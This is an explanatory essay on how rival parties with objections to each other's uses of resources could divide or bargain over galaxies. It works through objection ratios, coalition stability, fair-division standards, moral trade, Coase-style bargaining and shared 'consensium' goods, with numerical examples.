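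Two owners, A and B, divide R galaxies. A receives a fraction s of them and B receives the remaining 1 − s. Each owner gains one point for every galaxy it uses, and its objection ratio, r_A or r_B, is the number of points it loses for every galaxy the other uses:

u_A = R[s − r_A(1 − s)]

u_B = R[(1 − s) − r_B s]

If nobody used anything, each would score zero. A scores above zero if s/(1 − s), the size of A's share relative to B's, is greater than r_A. B scores above zero if the same quantity is less than 1/r_B. A split that benefits both must therefore satisfy

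r_A < s/(1 − s) < 1/r_B

Such a split exists only if r_A is less than 1/r_B, or in other words if r_A × r_B is less than 1.

Suppose A's ratio is 2 and B's is 0.3, so the product is 0.6. A's share must be more than twice B's but less than 3.33 times B's, so A needs between 67 and 77 percent. If A gets 70 percent of 1,000 galaxies, A scores 700 − 600 = 100 and B scores 300 − 210 = 90. An equal split, the obvious first proposal, fails because A would score 500 − 1,000 = −500, although B would score 500 − 150 = 350. The owner with the stronger objection needs the larger share, partly because this leaves less for the other to use.

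The number of galaxies, R, doesn't affect which splits pass the test, because it multiplies both scores and cancels out. Adding galaxies only makes each split's gains and losses larger. With 10,000 galaxies, the 70 percent split gives A 1,000 points and B 900, while A loses 5,000 under the equal split.

Letting the owners leave part of their shares idle does not help if the product r_A r_B is 1 or more. If A uses x galaxies and B uses y, both score above zero only if x is greater than r_A y and y is greater than r_B x. Putting the second condition into the first gives x greater than r_A r_B x, which is possible only if the product is below 1.

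### When both owners would prefer an empty universe

Now suppose that both owners have a ratio of 1.5 and 50 galaxies each. The product is 2.25, so no division can make both better off than if all the galaxies lay idle. Their scores depend on who uses its share:

| | B uses its 50 galaxies | B leaves them idle |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its 50 galaxies | A −25, B −25 | A 50, B −75 |
| A leaves them idle | A −75, B 50 | A 0, B 0 |

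As in the Hateful Society, where the ratio was 2, each owner does better by using its own galaxies whatever the other does, so each ends up with −25 instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the test fails, both owners can still gain by bargaining. When A leaves a galaxy idle, A loses one point and B gains 1.5, and vice versa, so if they shut down galaxies in pairs, one from each side, both gain half a point per pair. If their ratios are unequal, they can shut down different numbers of galaxies. For example, if A's ratio is 4 and B's is 0.5, A could shut down three galaxies for every one of B's. A would lose three points and gain four, while B would lose one and gain 1.5. In the right proportions, both owners can gain by expanding together if the product of their ratios is below 1, or by cutting back together if it is above 1.

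If the product is exactly 1, neither works and the situation is zero-sum. With ratios of 2 and 0.5, for example, B's score is always −0.5 times A's. Forethought's example is people who want more galactic-scale art installations than their cosmic rivals have. If two such owners each score the number of their own installations minus the number of the other's, both have a ratio of 1.

Two owners can be direct opposites even if their ratios do not multiply to exactly 1. A suffering-focused owner who keeps its half empty has no use for its own galaxies, and its pro-creation neighbour does not count an empty galaxy as a loss. Only the galaxies that the neighbour fills affect either score, and they raise the neighbour's and lower the other owner's, however heavily each weighs them. The product test cannot handle this case because one ratio is infinite and the other is zero, so an assessor has to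 write out the scores directly. The owners become easier to reconcile if either also cares about something else, such as how the new people live.

### More than two parties

Bergstrom and Rader (1978), in *An Economic Approach to Social Choice II*, imagine a village whose citizens all love to drive and all hate the traffic. No citizen cares which of the others are on the road, only how much they drive in total. Owners with nosy preferences may feel the same way about galaxies. If N of them have equal shares and the same objection ratio r, each scores

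u = (R/N)[1 − r(N − 1)]

With a ratio of 0.4 and 120 galaxies, two owners score 36 each, three score 8 and four score −6. The same level of objection that lets two parties benefit thus leaves four worse off than if none of them had used anything. For everyone to benefit, the ratio must be below 1/(N − 1), which is 0.01 for 101 parties. The size of the universe again cancels out, so this threshold depends only on the number of parties.

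If the ratios differ, each party needs a share of more than r/(1 + r), and the assessor can add up these minimum shares. A party with a ratio of 2 needs 66.7 percent and one with a ratio of 0.3 needs 23.1 percent, which leaves 10.2 percent for others. A third party with a ratio of 0.1 needs 9.1 percent, which fits. If its ratio were 0.2 instead, it would need 16.7 percent, bringing the total to 106 percent, and no division could satisfy all three. This assumes that every party objects to all the others. Five suffering-focused parties who approve of one another's empty galaxies count as a single party.

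A deal that helps two parties can also hurt everyone else. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, study rivals who trade copies of things like datasets. In their model, a laboratory scores one point for each dataset it holds and loses a fraction of a point for each one a competitor holds. Suppose four laboratories each have one different dataset and the fraction is 0.4. Each scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at first. When two of them swap copies, both gain 0.6 and each of the others loses 0.8. After every pair has swapped, all four laboratories hold all four datasets and score 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so they are all worse off than when they started, even though each swap benefited the two who made it.

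Yang and Kandasamy require only that each laboratory do at least as well by taking part as by staying out while the others trade. They do not promise that no laboratory will fall below its starting score, because a planner who did so would have to forbid many swaps, which the laboratories could then make privately. Similarly, an owner of galaxies may reasonably accept a division that it considers worse than an empty universe if the other owners would fill the universe even if it stayed out.

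### Values that do not grow in proportion

The size of the universe cancels out only because both the value of a party's own galaxies and its objection to the other's grow in proportion to their number. Suppose instead that two owners have x galaxies each, that the value of their own follows a logarithm, and that each loses a hundredth of a point for every galaxy the other uses:

u = ln(1 + x) − 0.01x

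| Galaxies each owner uses | Value of its own | Objection to the other's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.93 | 0.50 | 3.43 |
| 99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 500 | 6.22 | 5.00 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 10.00 | −3.09 |

As the number of galaxies grows, dividing them equally goes from benefiting both owners to harming both. An owner gains far more from its first few galaxies than it loses from its neighbour's use of the same number, but its hundredth adds only about 0.01, which is what it loses when its neighbour uses one more. Beyond that point, giving each owner another galaxy makes both worse off, and once each has about 650, both would be better off if neither had any. The logarithm favours sharing in Drexler's argument but counts against it here, because an owner gains less from each galaxy it adds but loses the same amount for each one its neighbour adds.

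The product test still works if the assessor applies it to the next galaxy instead of the whole share. An example from Bergstrom and Rader shows why. Two people each do something they enjoy that distresses the other, and each one's score is the amount they do minus half the square of the amount the other does. If both do one unit, each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both do three, each scores 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. The harm from a little more of the other person's activity is proportional to how much that person already does. Bergstrom and Rader find that no change can benefit both when the two amounts multiply to 1, except in cases where one person has reached the limit of what they can do. The amounts are the two objection ratios at that point, so this is the same condition as before.

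The effect of abundance reverses if the objection has a limit and the value of an owner's own galaxies does not. Suppose each owner gains one point for each galaxy it owns and loses 1.5 points for each galaxy its rival owns, up to a total loss of 10. With five galaxies each, they both score 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. With ten each they break even, and with a thousand each they score 990. An owner that wants no simulations anywhere has a limited objection like this. If it also wants as many galaxies as possible for itself, a large enough universe will compensate it.

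| Value of a party's own galaxies | Objection to others' use | Effect of more and more space, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion | Grows in proportion | The gain or loss grows but never changes sign |
| Grows ever more slowly, or stops | Grows in proportion | Everyone ends up worse off than with nothing |
| Grows in proportion | Reaches a ceiling | Everyone ends up better off |
| Reaches a ceiling | Reaches a ceiling | The score settles at the difference between the ceilings |

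The second row should worry anyone who hopes that satiable values will make the universe easy to divide, as in the plan for the Milky Way. If people with such values object to other people's galaxies in proportion to how many there are, no share of a large enough universe can make up for what others do with the rest. People who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 seem more likely to have objections with an upper limit, although they might abandon the limit if someone pointed it out.

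Forethought makes a related distinction between moral views that put an upper bound on the value of the universe and views that don't. The value a bounded view assigns also depends on whether it combines good and bad things before applying the bound or counts them separately. Suppose a universe has 100 units of good and 10 of bad, and goodness has a ceiling of 100. Either method gives a value of 90. Now make the universe a hundred times larger, with 10,000 units of good and 1,000 of bad. Combining them first gives a net total of 9,000, which the ceiling reduces to 100. Counting them separately gives 100 − 100 = 0 if badness also has a ceiling of 100, or 100 − 1,000 = −900 if badness has no ceiling.

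Moorhouse and MacAskill use the distinction to ask what would happen if people devoted a small but meaningful part of the universe to carrying out threats. They conclude that a mostly great future would be likely on a bounded view that combines good and bad, provided it does not weigh the bad much more heavily. On a bounded view that counts them separately, the future would be worth nothing at best, and less than nothing if badness has no lower bound. The same calculation applies to a neighbour's ordinary projects if the party judging them considers them bad. An assessor should therefore ask a party with satiable values whether any amount of good could make up for what it objects to. If not, a large enough universe may be worse than none.

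The problem remains on unbounded views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is uncertain on these views even if bad things carry no extra weight, because a party that always wants more resources loses something whenever anyone else uses them for a different purpose. Such a party may still be far better off than if the universe were empty. A division can therefore pass the product test while giving every party only a small part of what it hoped for.

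### What happens without an agreement

Two owners who can make binding promises need not lose anything when the universe grows, because they can agree to leave the extra space unused. In the logarithmic example, owners with a thousand galaxies each could promise to use only 99 and score 3.62 instead of −3.09. They would need a way to ensure that both kept the promise.

Bergstrom and Rader describe prices that would lead their two people to a similar compromise. The prices amount to a rule that neither person may do more of the distressing activity than they let the other do. Under this rule both choose one unit, because a second unit each would bring them more distress than enjoyment. The owners in the logarithmic example would stop at 99 galaxies for the same reason.

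However, a party that gains more space than its rival may refuse a compromise it would once have accepted. Suppose each of Bergstrom and Rader's two people can do at most two units. If both do two, each scores 2 − 2 = 0, so both prefer the compromise, which gives each of them 0.5. If the first person's limit then rises to three while the second's stays at two, the first can do three units and score at least 3 − 2 = 1, whatever the second does, and so has no reason to accept 0.5. If both went to their limits, the second person would score 2 − 4.5 = −2.5.

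The two can still reach an agreement, but on worse terms for the second person. If the first does 1.3 units and the second does 0.77, the scores are about 1 and −0.08. The second person accepts a result slightly worse than if neither had done anything, to avoid one that is much worse. The first person's extra capacity has lowered the second person's score by more than half a point, even though both could make binding promises throughout. If they had signed the original compromise before the limit rose, the second person would have kept a score of 0.5. Owners who expect a larger universe to increase their rivals' power therefore have a reason to settle terms early.

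#### War between exact opposites

Two parties in a zero-sum conflict may still agree on a division if the alternative is a war that costs both of them something. Suppose that A and B each have a ratio of 1, so that an even split is worth zero to both. If they fight, A has a probability p of winning all R galaxies and B has the remaining probability. The war also costs each of them c points, whoever wins. A's expected score from fighting is R(2p − 1) − c, whereas a share s is worth R(2s − 1). The expressions for B have the opposite sign apart from the cost. Both therefore prefer a peaceful division if A's share satisfies

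p − c/(2R) < s < p + c/(2R)

With 100 galaxies, equal odds of winning a war and a loss of 5 points from fighting it, A's share can be between 47.5 and 52.5 percent. With 1,000 galaxies and the same loss, the range shrinks to between 49.75 and 50.25 percent. A larger prize thus weakens the reason for peace relative to what is at stake, unless the losses from war grow too.

The owners must also broadly agree on who would win. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning the contest over 100 galaxies, each will demand at least 57.5 percent of them, and no division can give both that much.

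Only what both sides regard as a loss counts towards c. The deaths of their own people would count if each owner wanted its people to survive. The destruction of a galaxy that A would have used might not, because it is as good for B as it is bad for A. Two parties that were exact opposites about everything, including the war itself, would have no reason to make peace. This case is extreme, since a suffering-focused owner would presumably regret the misery of the war and a pro-creation owner would regret the deaths, so both would have some reason to avoid fighting.

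### When some parties can gain by leaving

With three or more parties, an agreement that benefits everyone may still collapse because a group can do better on its own. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by leaving. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) describes a game about garbage that has no such outcome. In the game, as described in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* (Abe, 2020), each player has one bag of garbage to dump in somebody's yard. If some of the players form a group, they dump all their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump all theirs on the group. If everyone joins the group, there are no outsiders to dump on, so the players must deal with all the bags themselves.

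With three players, any two can leave and dump their bags on the third. The two then have only one bag between them, so they will reject any arrangement that gives them more than one. This is true of all three pairs. Adding up the three pairs' bags counts each bag twice, so the total is six, but if no pair had more than one, the total would be at most three. Some pair will therefore always prefer to leave.

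Abe considers a later version in which players choose whose yard to use and have different amounts of garbage. Suppose the amounts are 3, 12 and 15. If everyone keeps their own garbage, the two players with more can dump all of theirs on the third, who can retaliate with only 3 units. If both have already done this, the third player is stuck with 27 units and cannot escape by refusing to cooperate, because the others could keep dumping the same amount. Abe proves that such bullying is always stable, in the sense that no group can guarantee itself a better position. He points out that a stable outcome may not be desirable. He also finds that a second round of dumping can make it easier for the players to keep their own garbage.

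A pact to leave galaxies idle is less fragile than this. Suppose four owners have 25 galaxies each and a ratio of 0.4. Each scores 0 if they all leave their galaxies idle and −5 if they all use them. If three break the pact and the fourth keeps it, the three score 25 − 20 = 5 each and the fourth scores −30. But the fourth can then gain 25 points by using its own galaxies, which lowers the other three to −5. The three should therefore stay in the pact if they expect the fourth to respond in its own interest, but they have a reason to leave if they think it will not notice in time.

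The assumption about outsiders also matters in work on pollution. Economists had long disagreed about how other countries would behave if a group left an environmental agreement. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (1997) shows that, under one plausible assumption, there is an agreement that no group of countries would want to leave. It combines a joint plan to reduce pollution with payments between countries. The idle-galaxy pact needs no payments when the owners are identical, but it might if some had much more to lose than others.

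Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, help explain why nosy preferences are harder to handle than ordinary competition. They first consider cases where one party's actions reduce what the others can do but don't otherwise affect them. Examples include people waiting for a machine, farmers sharing a river and creditors claiming a bankrupt company's assets. Parties who merely want the same galaxies are in this position. Atay and Trudeau prove that a stable division always exists in these cases, provided that groups expect outsiders to pursue their own interests and not to harm them out of spite.

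Their proof does not cover cases in which one party's actions directly lower another's score, as when an owner objects to its neighbour's simulations. The difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the harm. The three owners who break the pact gain 15 points between them if they can ignore the effect on the fourth, but lose 15 if they have to count its 30 lost points against themselves. Whether they gain overall therefore depends on whether the fourth owner's objection deserves any weight, which cannot be settled by calculation.

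### Fair divisions that benefit nobody

Economists and computer scientists have extended the usual standards of fair division to people who care about what others receive. *Externalities in Chore Division* (Sanpui, 2023) applies these standards to unwanted tasks. Proportionality requires that each of n people bear at most 1/n of the burden they would bear under the worst possible allocation. Swap envy-freeness requires that nobody would gain by swapping portions with someone else. Swap stability is stricter, because it also requires that nobody would gain if any two other people swapped theirs.

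These standards compare different ways of handing out the portions, but they do not compare them with handing out nothing. If two owners have 50 identical galaxies each and a ratio of 1.5, neither would gain by swapping, so their division is free of envy. An assessor who checked only for fairness would approve it, even though both owners score −25.

Swap stability is useful when a party objects more to some neighbours than to others. In one of Sanpui's examples, three people have portions that satisfy both of the weaker standards, but the first person still bears a burden of 2/9 because of what the second and third have. If those two exchanged portions, the first person's burden would fall to zero, and neither of the others would mind. An owner who objects to one neighbour's simulations but not to another's might likewise be satisfied if the other neighbour took the larger share. This would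 change who owns which galaxies without requiring anyone to use theirs differently.

Finding a fair division can be hard when different parts of the resource matter to people in different ways. With two people, a proportional division always exists and needs at most one cut. But Sanpui shows that no procedure can guarantee finding one in a finite number of steps if people can only be asked to value particular pieces or mark where they would cut. He also gives a method that approximates people's preferences to get as close as one likes to the best fair division, though greater precision takes more computation. These difficulties don't arise in the two-owner model because all galaxies are identical and a single number represents each owner's objection. In practice, an assessor may have to ask about each region separately, and about each neighbour who might use it.

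## Bargaining over how resources are used instead of who owns them

When no division of the galaxies satisfies every party, the parties can keep the existing borders and compensate one another for changing how they use their resources. Environmental charities already do this with forests. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in its part of the Amazon. Bolivia kept the land, but people elsewhere who cared about the forest gained a say in how Bolivia used it. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, counts more than 140 such swaps since then.

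Such deals are moral trades. Both sides may gain morally, as Victoria and Paul did, but *Moral Trade* also counts deals in which one side gains morally and the other gains only money. A trade can work if one party minds making a commitment less than the other values it. This is easiest when each is indifferent to the other's cause. In Pelc's example, a vegetarian gives up proprietary software for a year and a campaigner for open-source software gives up meat. An owner who fills galaxies with people on principle cares what happens there, so an objector has to find a change that the owner would mind only a little.

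Direct opponents can also trade if they share some other aim. *Moral Trade* describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who are each about to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns on gun control. Because the donations would cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support. The deal can work even if they disagree about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side achieves twice as much per dollar. Rebecca then expects the two donations to have the same net effect as $500 spent on her side alone, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

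Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on trades of this kind between Democrats and Republicans and between the two sides of the abortion debate. Majorities were open to both trades, though fewer people would trade over abortion. People with strong views were more reluctant, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word. Parties dividing a universe would probably have strong views too, so the majorities are only mildly encouraging. Two owners of galaxies could also agree to cancel opposed spending, such as money spent on winning over undecided neighbours, but this wouldn't change what either does with its own galaxies.

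### Giving up what the owner will miss least

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner decide the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most habitats. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and they are equally strong, so fighting gives each an expected score of 50.

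The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species. They would also add robot animals and wildlife simulations that skip the computations for suffering. Tomasik guesses that this would be worth about 60 to each side, with no risk of losing everything.

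Both sides gain from a compromise because the ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of termites. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve where the ecologists' score is 100 minus one-hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only 1 point, whereas raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19. In a compromise, each side makes only the concessions that lower its own score a little.

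The numbers are guesses, and some ecologists would value the substitutes much less. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods and said that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. If an ecologist would accept only real predators, the prey's suffering is part of what the ecologist wants to keep, and any concession may require a large sacrifice.

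### A bargain between a creator and an objector

Suppose a pro-creation party, the creator, holds 80 galaxies, and a suffering-focused party, the objector, holds 20 and leaves them empty. The creator can fill a galaxy plainly, which is worth 1 point to the creator and −1 to the objector. It can instead fill the galaxy carefully, using some resources to screen out lives of agony, which is worth 0.95 to the creator and −0.1 to the objector. An empty galaxy is worth 0 to both.

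| Arrangement | Creator's score | Objector's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 80 galaxies filled plainly, 20 empty | 80 | −80 |
| The creator fills its 80 carefully and gets nothing in return | 76 | −8 |
| The objector hands over 10, and the creator fills all 90 carefully | 85.5 | −9 |
| The objector hands over 20, and the creator fills all 100 carefully | 95 | −10 |

If the creator takes care in its own 80 galaxies, it loses 4 points and spares the objector a loss of 72. The creator won't do this for nothing, but the objector can offer it galaxies in return. For each galaxy the objector gives up, the creator gains 0.95 points and the objector loses only 0.1, because the objector was not using it and the creator will fill it carefully. If the objector gives up ten galaxies, the creator gains 5.5 points overall and the objector gains 71.

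Both sides can gain when a change in how resources are used helps the objector more than it hurts the user. Here care lowers the creator's score by 0.05 points per galaxy and raises the objector's by 0.9. The two can trade points one for one, because letting the creator fill an extra galaxy plainly gives the creator a point and takes one from the objector. They could therefore still make some deal if care lowered the creator's score by up to 0.9 points per galaxy. If it lowered the score by 0.3, the objector could exchange its 20 galaxies for care in two-thirds of the universe, but no longer for care everywhere. The creator would stay at 80 points, and the objector would rise from −80 to −40.

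*Moral Trade* notes that a deal that pleases both parties can make the world worse in the eyes of people who take no part in it. For example, an onlooker who opposes creating any new minds, however happy, would have preferred 80 full galaxies to 100.

#### Choosing one deal from many

If the creator promises care everywhere, it comes out ahead with any payment of more than 4.2 galaxies. The objector gains even if it hands over all 20. To choose among such deals, economists often use the rule proposed by Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the objector hands over t galaxies, the product is

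(0.95t − 4)(72 − 0.1t)

The product of the two sides' gains is 5.5 × 71 = 390.5 if ten galaxies are transferred and 15 × 70 = 1,050 if twenty are. It would keep rising up to 362 galaxies, so Nash's solution transfers all 20 and gives scores of 95 and −10. The objector then owns nothing but is 70 points better off than without a deal, if the creator keeps its promise.

An advantage of this rule is that nobody needs to compare one party's points with the other's. If the objector multiplied all its scores by ten, every product would also be ten times as large and the same deal would win. But other rules are reasonable too. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from different axioms and reach a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal that leaves the other no worse off. The creator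 could gain at most 18.9 points and the objector at most 71.6. Each gets about 83 percent of its maximum if the creator takes over all 20 galaxies and fills about 12 of the 100 plainly. The creator then scores 95.6 and the objector −20.9. Compared with the deal under Nash's rule, the objector loses about 11 points and the creator gains little more than half a point. A mediator would find it hard to defend that as an improvement, although both rules are mathematically sound.

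Both rules also favour the stronger party, because strength affects what each party gets without a deal. In Tomasik's example, if the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, Nash's solution would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik sees no way to avoid this, however unfair it seems. He would also hesitate to settle early on behalf of a movement that may grow. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell, where either choice can turn out to be a mistake. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

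### When there is no gentler way to use a galaxy

Now suppose that careful use is impossible, so every galaxy is either plainly filled or empty. Filling a galaxy gives the creator a point and takes one from the objector, emptying it does the reverse, and changing only its owner affects neither score. The scores always add up to zero, so once again every change that helps one party hurts the other.

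Tossing a coin does not give both parties a reason to make a deal, because their expected scores also add up to zero. Tomasik notes that parties with completely incompatible values gain nothing from compromise if they are also indifferent to risk, meaning they value a 50% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed half. They might still agree to avoid the losses of a war, or to fund something else that both value, as Rebecca and Christopher do.

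Bargaining over use therefore depends largely on whether careful use exists and how well it works. A party that objects to suffering can ask for many changes, but none would satisfy a party that objects to the mere presence of minds, because treating minds well does not reduce their number.

### Who pays, and whether there is a deal

So far the creator has been free to fill its galaxies as it likes. Suppose instead that the objector can veto any creation of new people, anywhere. Without a deal, all 100 galaxies stay empty and both parties score zero. The creator would score 95 if it could fill them carefully, but the objector would lose 10 points, and the creator has nothing to offer in return. The objector has no use for more galaxies, because it would leave them empty, and a promise of care only makes creation less bad for it. The universe therefore stays empty, even though the parties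 have the same values as when their bargain filled it.

The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives the standard account of how rights affect bargains. Coase describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. He points out that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting the farmer harms the rancher, just as letting the cattle roam harms the farmer. Similarly, a rule that spares the objector's feelings deprives the creator of what it values.

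Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, explain the Coase theorem with a model of two firms, one of which pollutes the other's water. Suppose the polluter sells each unit for 10, making q units costs it q²/2, and each unit causes 4 in damage downstream. If the polluter considers only its own profit, it makes 10 units, earns 50 and causes 40 in damage. The two firms' combined profit is highest at 6 units, when the polluter earns 42 and causes 24 in damage.

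| Who holds the right | Output without a deal | Output with a deal | Payment that suits both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polluter may pollute | 10 | 6 | 8 to 16, from the downstream firm |
| The downstream firm may forbid pollution | 0 | 6 | 24 to 42, from the polluter |

Who holds the right determines who pays, but the parties reach the same output either way. Scheid and colleagues note that this result, the Coase theorem, requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs and a means of payment, and that textbooks usually assume the parties know their own interests and each other's. They mention an earlier study in which Danish waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less, but the theorem failed because its assumptions did not hold.

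In the veto example, the creator has nothing to offer in exchange for the objector's consent. Suppose both parties also want energy for other purposes and value each unit at one point. The creator could then offer the objector anything between 10 and 95 units in exchange for consent to 100 carefully filled galaxies. The galaxies would end up just as they do when the creator is free to fill them, but the creator would have less energy and the objector more. Someone dividing the universe should therefore make sure that each party holds something the others want, as well as deciding who has which rights. The calculation doesn't settle the moral question of which party deserves the right in the first place.

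### Changing simulations instead of banning them

An owner who objects to a rival's simulations can use the same method, asking the rival to restrict their content, exclude certain kinds of mind or meet a welfare standard. Suppose the simulations are worth 100 points to the rival and −100 to the objector, and that the two can transfer energy to each other, valued at one point per unit.

| Change to the rival's simulations | Cost to the rival | Gain to the objector |
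|---|---|---|
| Restrict content: no wars, famines or torture | 5 | 40 |
| Exclude certain minds: simulated animals act normally but feel nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Set a welfare standard: every inhabitant has pain relief and may leave | 15 | 20 |
| Shut down whatever remains | 70 | 10 |

The rival would lose 100 points from a complete shutdown and the objector would gain 100, so neither has a reason to bargain over one. But if they consider the changes separately, the rival would lose 30 points from the first three and the objector would gain 90, so any transfer of between 30 and 90 units from the objector to the rival would benefit both.

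These numbers apply to an objector who minds some things more than others. An objector who wants no simulations anywhere would value the first three changes at 0 and the shutdown at 100, which is exactly what the rival would lose from it. The rival might also lose more from the changes than the table shows. A simulated wolf that feels no hunger may not hunt like a real one, which would matter to a rival who runs the simulations to study wolves. Nobody yet knows how much of an animal's behaviour a simulation can reproduce without reproducing the animal's feelings.

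In an example from Tomasik, a company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and robot welfarists campaign for a ban. They settle on a rule that allows the algorithm only if the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. Most of the suffering stops, and the company keeps the uses it values most because it chooses which exceptions to seek. On a cosmic scale, Tomasik suggests, people who want to minimise suffering could give up stars and planets they would otherwise have controlled in exchange for others running computations that do not suffer but need slightly more resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought similarly expects that even if most people care little about digital minds, the minority who do care will secure much better treatment for them if the improvements take few resources. Some objectors will refuse any such compensation,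 as the moral absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' experiments did.

### Goods that serve two values at once

A carefully filled galaxy gives the creator 95 percent of what it wants from a galaxy and avoids 90 percent of what the objector minds. Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for something that serves two sets of values with the same resources. In its example, hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom. Instead of dividing their resources, the two groups could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

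Suppose two parties each find a hybrid use of resources a fraction h as good as their own favourite use of them. If they split the resources evenly and each spends its half on its favourite, each scores 0.5. If they put everything into the hybrid, each scores h, so they should choose it if h is above 0.5. Even a perfect hybrid would only double their scores. With a hundred parties, a hybrid only has to be more than 1 percent as good as each one's favourite, and a perfect one would raise their scores a hundredfold. But Forethought doubts, in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, that a single good could be nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

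Hybrids also change who gets what. Tomasik imagines a party that wants only paperclips and is twice as powerful as one that wants only staples, so they would divide the resources two to one. Then someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside. The staple party can now offer to include paperclips in exchange for a larger share. Suppose resources spent on staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips alone. Nash's solution then gives the staple party half of all resources instead of a third. The paperclip party also gains, because the paperclips inside the staples raise its total from 67 to 75 percent of what it could make with all the resources. With this design, Oesterheld's paperclip queen and staple king would have had something to trade.

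#### Why similar views can have less to trade

Parties with similar values can find it harder to agree on hybrids than parties whose values differ more. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think religious worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but nobody can worship both gods in the same act. Either of them could probably trade more with Claudia, for instance by building temples that leave the forest standing. Two total utilitarians with different theories of wellbeing face the same problem as Annie and Bob.

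A wide difference in values helps people trade only if they care about different things. The creator and the objector are far apart on a single question, and they gain from trade only because one cares about how many lives there are and the other about the worst lives. Pelc worries that political polarisation removes such opportunities for trade, because when people's views on religion, the climate and vaccines all line up with their party, opponents have fewer side issues that matter a lot to one of them and hardly at all to the other. He also argues that if each person cared about a different issue and no others, perfect trade could satisfy everyone as fully as complete moral agreement.

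### Goods that every party values

When many parties are involved, Forethought proposes looking for something they all value a little instead of a hybrid that nearly satisfies each one. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something everyone values wherever it is, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places no value on simulations of anyone else. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations and scores 1. If they all choose consensium, each scores 1,000, because each values all million galaxies at 0.001.

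The gain depends on the number of owners. With two, consensium everywhere would give each a score of only 0.002, so both would keep their simulations. The number of owners has to exceed the ratio between the two values, and Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible. A universe divided among a handful of great powers would gain little this way. Coordination also would not change how much people contribute to shared goods if they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on them regardless of how much good it does, as many seem to do now.

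The proposal also assumes that nobody dislikes consensium. Suppose one of the million owners dislikes it as much as the others like it, perhaps because some inhabitants of any large civilisation suffer, but still enjoys simulations of itself. If the other 999,999 go ahead without this owner, its score falls from 1 to about −999.

The others could easily compensate this owner. If they gave it 999 extra galaxies for its own simulations, it would score 1,000 − 999 = 1, the same as before, while everybody else would score 999 instead of 1,000. They could even compensate an owner with a much stronger objection. If the objector loses r points for each galaxy of consensium, it needs (1 + 1,000,000r)/(1 + r) galaxies in all to be as well off as before.

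| Points the objector loses per galaxy of consensium | Galaxies it needs | Score of every other owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | about 500,000 | about 500 |
| 10 | about 909,000 | about 91 |
| 999 | about 999,000 | 1 |

The parties can therefore keep a shared good that one of them objects to by giving the objector extra galaxies, provided it has a use for them. No number of extra galaxies would compensate a suffering-focused owner that leaves its galaxies empty, because it has no use for more. The others could still change the good itself by screening out the worst lives, though each of them would give up something they value. Offering compensation might also lead other people to pretend to object so that they receive it too.

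Whether the others pay depends on the rights they start with. If the plan requires unanimous consent, the objector can hold out for compensation. If any group may pool its own galaxies, the rest can go ahead without the objector. If a government taxes everyone, the objector has to help pay for what it dislikes. Forethought favours taxation because people have a strong incentive to let others fund shared goods while they keep their own simulations. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove that incentive, but a single refusal would block it. If 90 percent were enough, each person would expect their own choice not to affect the outcome. Forethought also raises the possibility that people could alter their own minds to stop valuing the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

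Forethought acknowledges that coalitions might fund things others dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It expects the benefits to outweigh this because most people's values are not directly opposed. That seems reasonable for people in general, but it doesn't help the few whose values are opposed. A better-coordinated majority can also do more of what those few object to.

### Parties that would rather gamble

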